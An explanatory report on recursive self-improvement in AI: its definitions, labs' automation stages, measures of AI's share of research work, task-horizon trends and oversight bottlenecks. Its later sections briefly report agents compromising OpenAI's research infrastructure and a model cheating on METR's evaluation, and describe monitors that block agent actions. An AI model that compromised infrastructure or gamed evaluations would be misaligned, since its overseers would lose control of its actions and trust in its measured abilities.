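# Full recursive self-improvement: AI that builds its own successors without people

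## What full recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. In its full form, an AI system designs, trains and tests a more capable successor without people, and the successor can do the same. As of December 2026, no company has reported such a system. Several are working towards one, and two of the largest have published accounts of their progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its account in June 2026, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one in September. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it has become a practical matter because AI models now write much of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop the next models.

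### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable built so far, is a large neural network. Its behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set up a training process that finds these weights, rather than setting them by hand.

The work begins with choosing what to try. A researcher might want to change the network's internal design, add a new source of data, or reward the model differently during training. Every test takes compute (the computing power for training models, running them and doing experiments), so most ideas never get a proper trial. The next step is writing the code, which at the leading companies is now often done by an agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. Teams also prepare data by gathering text, code and images, removing duplicates and junk, and adding material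 generated by older models. They test a promising idea in small trials before risking it in the main training run.

Pretraining comes next. The network receives passages of text and predicts the next fragment of each. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely. This step repeats an enormous number of times. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" because people choose the optimisation step but not the mechanisms that form inside the network as the step repeats.

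A freshly pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this in post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of software tests or another model. Post-training also includes much of the work on alignment, which is how far a model's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend.

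Throughout this process, developers test what the model can do, whether it has dangerous skills and how it behaves under pressure. They use the results to decide whether to deploy it, either to the public or only to their own staff. Problems that appear in use help them decide what to try next.

These steps share tasks and depend on one another, so they don't form a simple sequence. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty tasks in AI research and development, groups them by kind of work (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) rather than by training stage, partly because a task such as writing experiment code turns up at several stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists designing improvements, writing evaluations, building the software to test ideas at scale, catching bugs and misbehaviour during training, and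 merging the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any one of these can hold up the rest.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Both include routine work and hard choices, so the division doesn't separate what AI can do from what it can't. Favaro and Clark illustrate the range with an employee's career. A newcomer is asked to fix a broken export button, someone with more experience has to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In June Anthropic placed the remaining gap between Claude and people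 at that senior end, in both engineering and research. The missing ability is usually called research judgement or research taste. It means choosing problems and experiments, knowing which results to trust, and dropping dead ends.

### Anthropic's definition, word by word

Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Each part of that definition is a different requirement.

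A *successor* is the next, more capable model, newly trained as a separate network. The model that builds it does not change during the work and may keep running alongside it. Some writers use a broader definition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. The word "self" is loose in either case. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the self is supposed to be, and a footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the word means only that the process acts on itself, with no philosophical claim attached. The improving system also need not be a single model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) attributes self-improvement to a whole research operation, which may include people, laboratories, computers and testing procedures.

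*Fully autonomously* means that no step waits for a person, a condition also known as a closed loop. An AI agent can complete a task successfully without meeting this condition. When OpenAI examined its researchers' use of coding agents over six months of 2026, it found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Full autonomy doesn't necessarily require AI to take over every job people now do in a laboratory, because some of those jobs may become unnecessary. Epoch AI rates each task in its catalogue from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end), and full self-improvement might not require a 5 for every task. For example, AI systems may not need a memo summarising the key findings if they can pass results to one another in some other way.

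*Recursive* is the most demanding of the three. Each round has to produce a system that is better at carrying out the next round, and many systems that run in repeated rounds don't meet that condition. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an automated procedure for making language models harder to trick into unsafe answers. In each round it attacks the current model, collects the attacks that worked, tries out training recipes in pilot runs and trains at full scale with the promising ones. The new version that gained most in safety without losing too much general ability becomes the target of the next round. Averaged over four models, the success rate of one demanding type of attack, which the training had not included, fell from 86% to 31%. Zheng and colleagues note that they use "recursive" in a bounded sense, since the search procedure and the tests stay fixed and only the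 target changes. The safer model does no research, so its improvement doesn't make the next round faster or more effective.

Much of today's automated research has the same limitation. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that agents make their products more efficient, for instance by speeding up training code, but don't make the research process itself more efficient.

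A model that built one successor would not meet the definition unless that successor went on to build its own. The successor might be better at law and medicine but no better at AI research. Or the first round might use up the easy improvements, leaving a second round that needs an idea neither model can supply. The process doesn't have to be fast, and a gain of 1% per generation would qualify.

### One term, two senses

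In June, Favaro and Clark used "recursive self-improvement", without a qualifier, for the fully autonomous case and wrote of it, "We are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), used the same term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and wrote that "it is starting to happen". That sentence links to Favaro and Clark's essay.

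A change of meaning is the better explanation, although events could have moved that far over one summer, and Amodei does think AI progress sped up sharply around then. His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which makes sense only if it has not happened yet. So by November he was using "full" to mark the strong sense. OpenAI makes the same distinction when it reports progress toward RSI (the usual abbreviation) while admitting that it does not know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely.

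Usage varies elsewhere. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", which AI systems have been doing for some time. Fortune's (2026) definition requires that models design and build the next generation "with little human intervention", which falls between Willison's sense and full autonomy. *From AGI to ASI* starts from the broad meaning, AI helping with its own research and development, then singles out full autonomy as the case that might produce an explosive jump in capability.

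A headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun is true in one sense of the term and false in the other, and people can easily mistake evidence for the weaker claim for evidence of the stronger one. This report therefore uses two terms. *Full recursive self-improvement* means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without any human work, and that the successor can do the same. *Partial self-improvement* means that AI speeds up the building of better AI while people still set directions or judge results. It ranges from a chatbot suggesting a few lines of code to a laboratory where people make one decision a month.

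### Other things that go by the name of self-improvement

Researchers also apply the label to much more modest work than either of these. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, most of them from 2026, and sorts them along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour while in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that determines what counts as better, or the research process itself. The second is how much of the loop runs without people. At one end, a person reviews every change ("human in the loop"). In the middle, a person only audits the outcomes and controls deployment, while an automatic signal steers the process ("human on the loop"). At the other end, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review.

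Four activities in particular invite confusion with full recursive self-improvement.

| Activity | Example | What improves | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises its own answer | Self-Refine | One output | The weights stay as they were |
| A model trains on its own outputs | STaR | The model's weights | People design the method and choose the goal |
| An agent rewrites its own code | Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around the model | It trains no new model |
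| AI writes research papers | The AI Scientist | The stock of findings | A paper is not a successor |

Training a model on its own outputs looks closest to full recursive self-improvement, since it changes the model itself. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and developers train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The method depends heavily on those known answers. Chen and colleagues find that such methods do well in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result, and degrade where it can't. Language models also largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

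The survey classes nearly all of this literature as "bounded self-refinement", which is improvement against a fixed external standard. It contrasts this with "open-ended" self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. This distinction differs slightly from Anthropic's. An AI system that built a series of successors, all judged by tests people had written years before, would meet Anthropic's definition but still count as bounded in the survey.

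Of the published systems in the survey, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the whole post-training of a mid-sized model with no person involved. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The finished model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed 8th of about 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while its external score was flat, and it adjusted its search. But people had set the objective and the range of options, and the run covered only post-training. Company laboratories may well have gone further, since the survey can include only what they choose to publish.

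### What would still depend on people

"No human work in the process" means that people do none of the work of developing the model. The process would still depend on many things that people make and maintain.

Full recursive self-improvement would still require chips and electricity. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI systems found ways to use it more efficiently. Adding compute requires chip factories and grid connections, which better training code does not build. Someone would also have to pay for the AI systems' work. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent usage, was running more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, excluding the cost of training runs.

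Developers have already withheld permission for some AI training and research. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that its training runs relied on, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic has pledged that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The pledge is a human restriction on using one model to develop the next, although Häggström (2026), who quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly small.

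Human oversight complicates the definition. Anthropic expects that under full self-improvement people would move mostly into oversight, validation and verification, which sounds like human work in the process. The sensible test is whether development has to wait for that work. If people watch the system, audit its results and can stop it, but the next training run starts without them, the loop is closed. If each new model needs a person's approval before it can start on the next, the loop is still open and the self-improvement is partial, even if people do little else. A company could therefore choose to keep a person in the loop long after it had any technical need for one.

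### From Good's argument to trained successors

The mathematician Irving John Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Salvaggio credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the later term, "recursive self-improvement".

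Good's premise is stronger than the argument needs. A system that was superb at AI research but mediocre at everything else could start the same chain. Pachocki similarly observes that AI must surpass people in enough abilities, though not necessarily all, to matter greatly in the world.

Good left open how a machine would determine that a new design was better. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed requiring a proof. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is a program that contains a formal description of itself and its goal. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite serves the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further. If the formal description is accurate, the machine never makes a change whose expected result is worse than making no change.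 However, useful proofs about complicated programs are extremely hard to find.

Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, sorted self-changing software into three kinds in 2015. Some programs modify themselves without getting better, for example to disguise their code. Others tune themselves within a fixed design. Only the third kind, which undergoes recursive self-improvement proper, can replace its own methods repeatedly, with each version better than the last at producing the next. Anthropic's definition keeps that last condition, but the next version is a newly trained model instead of a rewritten program.

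That change removes the proof, because no one can derive from a training recipe what the finished network will do. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, and that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. An AI system building its successor would also have to train the new model before testing it, and any fault the tests missed would remain in the model that builds the next one.

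## The stages by which people do less of the work

No AI system yet trains and tests its own successor, but people already do far less of the work of AI development than they did in 2021. Anthropic divides the change into five stages. At first people did everything, then they worked with chatbots, and later with coding agents. By June 2026 the company had reached the fourth stage, autonomous agents that delegate work to other agents. The fifth, which it calls closing the loop, has no date. Chen and colleagues use these stages as vocabulary for their survey, not as evidence, and place most published research in the coding agent and autonomous agent stages.

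Anthropic describes each stage in only a sentence or two. Together with the rest of its essay, those descriptions suggest roughly this division of labour:

| Stage | Sets the goal | Picks the method | Writes the code | Runs it | Checks the result | Approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (2021–2023) | People | People | People | People | People | People |
| Chatbots (2023–2025) | People | People | People, with snippets from a chatbot | People | People | People |
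| Coding agents (2025–2026) | People | Mostly people | Agents and people | Agents and people | People | People |
| Autonomous agents (June 2026) | People | Often agents | Mostly agents | Agents | Agents and people | People |
| Closed loop (no date) | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |

### One fault, five ways of fixing it

Anthropic reports an incident from the autonomous-agent stage. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs that train models on the company's shared computers. The same fault would have required very different work at each of the other stages.

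In its early years Anthropic worked like any other technology company, and its people wrote code and documents on laptops. An engineer facing the crashes would have read the error messages, guessed at a cause, changed one setting, restarted a job and waited to see whether it failed again. A colleague would have checked the fix before it was merged. Anthropic estimates that the job would have taken two to three days of work.

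With a chatbot, the engineer could have pasted in an error message and received a list of likely causes, or a short script for searching the logs. At this stage, staff copied such snippets into their own editors. The chatbot had no access to the machines, so a person had to decide whether to test each suggestion, run the test and type in what happened. Claude's share of Anthropic's code stayed in the low single digits until February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

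Coding agents could edit files directly and sometimes write whole ones. An engineer who suspected a particular part of the upgrade could have asked an agent to write a test for it and then a patch, while still directing the overall investigation. The boundary with the next stage is blurry. Anthropic lists running code as something autonomous agents do, but elsewhere in the same essay says Claude first ran code in 2025. Running code matters because an agent that can see its program fail can try again without waiting for anyone.

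In the actual incident, the engineer gave Claude a goal, some text and access to the computers, but little else, and Claude worked out the method. It went through the running jobs and tested environment settings, which are values a program reads when it starts, one at a time. It traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, a switch that normally helps programmers look for faults. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours.

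Anthropic chose to publish this success, and the two to three days is an estimate, as no engineer solved the same problem by hand for comparison. Debugging also suits agents unusually well. Claude could quickly find out whether each guess was right by checking whether the job still crashed.

In a closed loop, the agents running the training would notice the crashes themselves, find the flag, fix it and restart the jobs. They would also have to make decisions that the engineer had already made for Claude: whether the crashes were worth investigating, whether to repair the upgrade or undo it, and how much compute to spend on finding the cause. Someone might read about the episode later, but the agents would not hold any jobs until then.

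### The ladder of tasks

Anthropic's example of an employee's career, from fixing an export button to planning the next quarter, can be divided into three levels of work. These are carrying out a specified task, finding a method for a given goal, and choosing the goal. For the crashing jobs, the first level would be "turn off this flag" and the second would be "find out why the jobs are crashing". The third would be deciding whether the team should spend its week on the crashes or on preparing the next training run.

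In engineering, Claude has reached the middle stage, where Anthropic's staff still set the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In research, Anthropic is confident only about the first stage, where Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It has some evidence that Claude has reached the middle stage in research too, including a safety project in which agents designed every experiment after people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The term "autonomous agents" can therefore describe systems that need quite different amounts of human work, depending on the task.

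The top stage is setting research directions, where Claude still falls short in both fields, and it is also harder to test. Chen and colleagues split it into verifying that a result is good and choosing what deserves evaluation in the first place. Better checking methods can help with verification, but none of the methods they rank, from formal proofs down to a model's opinion of its own work, helps with choosing what to evaluate. For example, restarting a job shows whether the flag caused the crash, but no result from that same afternoon can show whether fixing the crash was the best use of the day.

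### From writing to reviewing to oversight

People tend to keep the work that AI does worse than they do, and the amount of such work has been shrinking, starting with the lowest-level tasks. Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to review Claude's code instead. Many of them think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. One employee had not written any code for about five months.

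Review then becomes the bottleneck, because a company can produce more code by running more agents, while the amount a person can carefully read in a day hardly changes. Suppose a software change takes ten hours, eight to write and two to review. If agents cut the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours, a little over three times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of review would remain, so the process could be at most five times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, which was originally about the speed of computers.

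This calculation is optimistic, since faster writing also means more changes to review. A team that submits five times as many changes needs five times as many hours of review, unless it reviews them less carefully. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the total time people worked. An hour of agent time may include a lot of waiting for programs to finish, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents did three times as much work. But people would need roughly three workdays to watch everything the agents did in one.

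The obvious response is to have AI do the reviewing as well. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can go in. When the company ran this reviewer over past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is more impressive than it sounds, because the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs. However, the test provides little evidence of how well Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, since the reviewer would miss any bug that falls in a blind spot it shares with the writer.

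When experiments take almost no human time to run, a similar backlog forms at a later stage. Anthropic reports having far more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. People therefore spend more of their time deciding which experiments deserve the compute, so setting direction becomes a larger part of their work even while the number of people stays the same.

When people can no longer look at most of the work, their remaining role is to oversee it. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (ABC News, 2026). One monitoring system examines the agents' actions before they happen and can block them. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that this system blocked about one in every 47,000 actions that month, out of more than a billion. Another system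 reads transcripts of finished work. It flags around 100,000 a week for further checks, and a human reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority.

People read only about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. This may be sensible, since most flags are probably false alarms or minor lapses. But it makes people dependent on the monitor's ranking, because nobody sees a serious problem if the monitor gives it a low priority.

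People may also become worse at oversight as they do less of the underlying work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another, such as help getting a script to run. At OpenAI, fewer researchers come to the sessions where other teams help them troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Agents are good at this kind of help, but people also used those conversations to learn how the systems worked, which a reviewer needs to know. The evidence for any loss of skill is so far anecdotal.

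### Counting the work that people still do

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The company counts the lines merged into production, the software it runs, and identifies those Claude wrote. Its leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. People therefore typed less than a fifth of the merged code.

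A share of lines mostly measures who typed the code. An engineer might describe a change in detail, reject two attempts and accept the third, and every line would still count as Claude's. The measure also gives a long routine file far more weight than a one-line repair such as turning off the debugging flag, even though the repair may have taken much more thought.

Anthropic has also measured how often Claude succeeds at whole tasks. The company sorts Claude Code sessions into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended work. Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded at 76% of these in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude judged the sessions and counted one as successful only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

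That standard doesn't count a session as a success if it needed even one correction, but it can still count faulty work. A judge looking at a finished session can't know about a fault that will appear a month later, and a judge built on the same kind of model may accept the same mistakes. The success rate also depends on what staff choose to delegate. It could rise without any improvement in the model as they learn what Claude can handle, or fall if they delegate more ambitious work. These effects are probably too small to explain a rise of 50 percentage points, but I wouldn't conclude much from a difference of five.

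OpenAI's success rates can't be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies count successes differently. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and it counts a task as a success even if someone stepped in along the way. Anthropic's judge might have marked many of OpenAI's successes on longer tasks as failures.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers AI research and development as a whole. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, which included messages between staff, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude then rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

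By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" is the fourth level, at which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, had reached at least "collaboration", at which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. Claude therefore still did most of its work under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

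The 26% is a better guide than the 80% to what people still do, because it covers more than code and measures who carried the task through. It has the same weakness as the session figure, which is that Claude rates Claude. It may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed, because a task counts only once it reaches the fourth level. A modest improvement in many tasks just below that level would produce a big jump.

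OpenAI has no single index of this kind, but its data suggest that people there keep the same role. When it sorted its agents' text by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Elon Musk has been vaguer about his company xAI. In March he said people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on its Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

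The one substantial outside check came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by the website Globaia, AI was mainly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". This agrees with Anthropic's count of no fully autonomous work. However, outsiders cannot examine the basis for METR's findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

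### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI describes its progress in terms of jobs. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals that he thought plausible: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Engadget, 2026).

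On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. This is the lowest stage on Anthropic's scale, though with very long tasks.

The claim is believable, but the target was lenient. OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result. The words "under human direction" also allow for a lot of help. People often had to step in on tasks of four to eight hours, and the definition extends to tasks several times as long. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since human interns need help too, but "intern" describes the length of the tasks better than it describes how long the AI can safely work unsupervised.

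OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an automated researcher that advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision. The company says it is making strong progress. Meeting that goal would not be full recursive self-improvement if the work had to wait for its supervisors' decisions.

### Where other scales put the end

The large AI companies also have safety frameworks, which name capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Automated AI research is one of these capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents, and the definitions below come from the 2025 versions. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has its own scale, which continues well past the automation of research.

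| Scale | A lesser mark | The furthest mark | What the furthest mark measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's five stages | Agents delegate to other agents | Agents build and train models themselves | Autonomy |
| OpenAI's goals | A research intern | A researcher under human supervision | Skill |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | AI progress runs at twice its average pace of 2018–2024 | Speed |
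| OpenAI's framework (2025) | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Skill or speed |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Autonomy and cost |
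| AI Futures Project | AI replaces a company's coders, and later its researchers | Superintelligence | Skill at all intellectual work |

The biggest disagreement is over whether the last stage depends on who does the work or how fast it goes. A company might have agents do everything except approve each new model, which a committee does in one day. That company would never close the loop, but it might produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. It would then reach the highest level in OpenAI's framework but only the fourth of Anthropic's five stages. A closed loop that improved its models by 1% a year would reach Anthropic's last stage but not OpenAI's highest level.

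Speed seems to me a more useful test of danger than autonomy, because a company can keep one person in the process indefinitely and still move too fast for anyone else to respond. METR (2026) raised a version of this problem in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, objecting that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. Autonomy matters more for judging human control, because even a slow process could lead to an outcome nobody chose if nobody directs it.

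Only Google DeepMind's scale includes a condition about cost. An AI system that could replace a research team, but only at a hundred times the price, would change little until it became cheaper. Unlike the other scales, the AI Futures Project's puts the replacement of human researchers in the middle. Its later milestones concern what automated research produces, measured by how far AI surpasses people at everything else.

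These differences already affect how people describe today's models. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low. These assessments are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the outcome it warns about occurs.

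Speed thresholds are also hard to apply because nobody agrees on how to convert faster staff into faster progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress by making its employees more productive would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Staff had put that gain at about fourfold, which would imply that doubling takes something like a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research rejects the estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up each person's work about fivefold would be enough. A company with a fourfold gain would therefore be far from doubling its progress by Anthropic's conversion but almost there by Redwood's.

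## Three expectations about what happens next

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic described three possible futures. Progress could stall, leaving the world to absorb AI not much better than today's. AI could do most of the work of building new models while people went on choosing directions and judging results. Or AI systems could build their own successors without people. Anthropic considered a stall unlikely and thought the evidence pointed towards people continuing to choose the direction, but it still worried that AI might build its own successors without them.

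All three expectations have defenders outside the company. Many of these defenders argue from the same graph, which shows the length of tasks AI models can complete.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, the organisation that assessed Anthropic in the autumn, makes this graph. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

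In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a task horizon of about four minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon's doubling time across the field fell from seven months to about four. In June it expected models to become able to complete tasks of several days during 2026 and tasks of weeks in 2027.

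The figures for the strongest models are rough. METR needs hard tasks that a model fails as well as easy ones it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

The growth trend is less uncertain than any single estimate of a time horizon. Growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years means the horizon doubled every 3.2 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only 5 hours, the doubling time was 3.9 months, which is still very fast. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was 2.4 months.

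A bigger problem is that useful tests are running out. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, scores went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

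METR ran into the same difficulty. The tasks behind its first graph mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even an expanded set as nearly saturated. METR could estimate only "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April but declined to release publicly. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated.

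METR published its latest measurement on November 20, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. So models reached tasks of several days on schedule. At that rate, they would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027 and year-long tasks about a year later. But the human times for the added long tasks are estimates, and the projection to year-long tasks assumes more than five further doublings.

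A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the growth in 2024 somewhat less impressive. It affects the growth since early 2025 less, because horizons had by then passed the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

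*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a more damaging comparison, between METR's results and data OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, METR's results would imply a horizon for the companies' models 33 times as long as OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google observed. Unlike much real work, a test task comes with everything needed to solve it.

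If that gap stayed constant, it would only mean a delay of about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at the recent rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap widened. Four months is a short period, and staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved. Still, anyone who projects METR's trend onto laboratory work needs to explain the slower growth.

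### Why progress might level off

An exponential trend may turn out to be the first part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens near a ceiling. In the standard (logistic) version, the growth rate is the original rate multiplied by 1 − x/L, where x is the current level and L is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth.

If the time horizon started out doubling every four months and had a ceiling of 160 hours, about a working month, its growth at 16 hours would have slowed only to a pace of one doubling every 4.4 months. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, far too wide to reveal such a small slowdown. Anthropic's June statement that it had "not yet seen that curve bend" was therefore true but weak evidence against such a ceiling. The November measurement is better evidence. At 40 hours, the same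 curve would have slowed to one doubling every 5.3 months, but the measured pace was one every 3.6 months. That counts against a ceiling as low as 160 hours, though not against one of several thousand.

Anthropic gives two possible causes of a ceiling. More compute and data may not produce research judgement, in which case further progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design behind all current frontier models. Or progress may be limited by the supply of power, chips and fast connections between chips. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, includes a sceptical comment from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who also points to "data and compute bottlenecks".

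The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models are the wrong design. They produce an answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on those before it. If every fragment has an independent chance *e* of making the answer wrong, then an answer of *n* fragments stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 fragments stays correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 fragments stays correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

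LeCun also argues that text conveys little about how objects behave, which a child learns by watching and handling them. He therefore expects a model trained mainly on text to lack a "world model", an internal picture good enough to predict the results of actions and to plan with. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed systems that learn by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds them.

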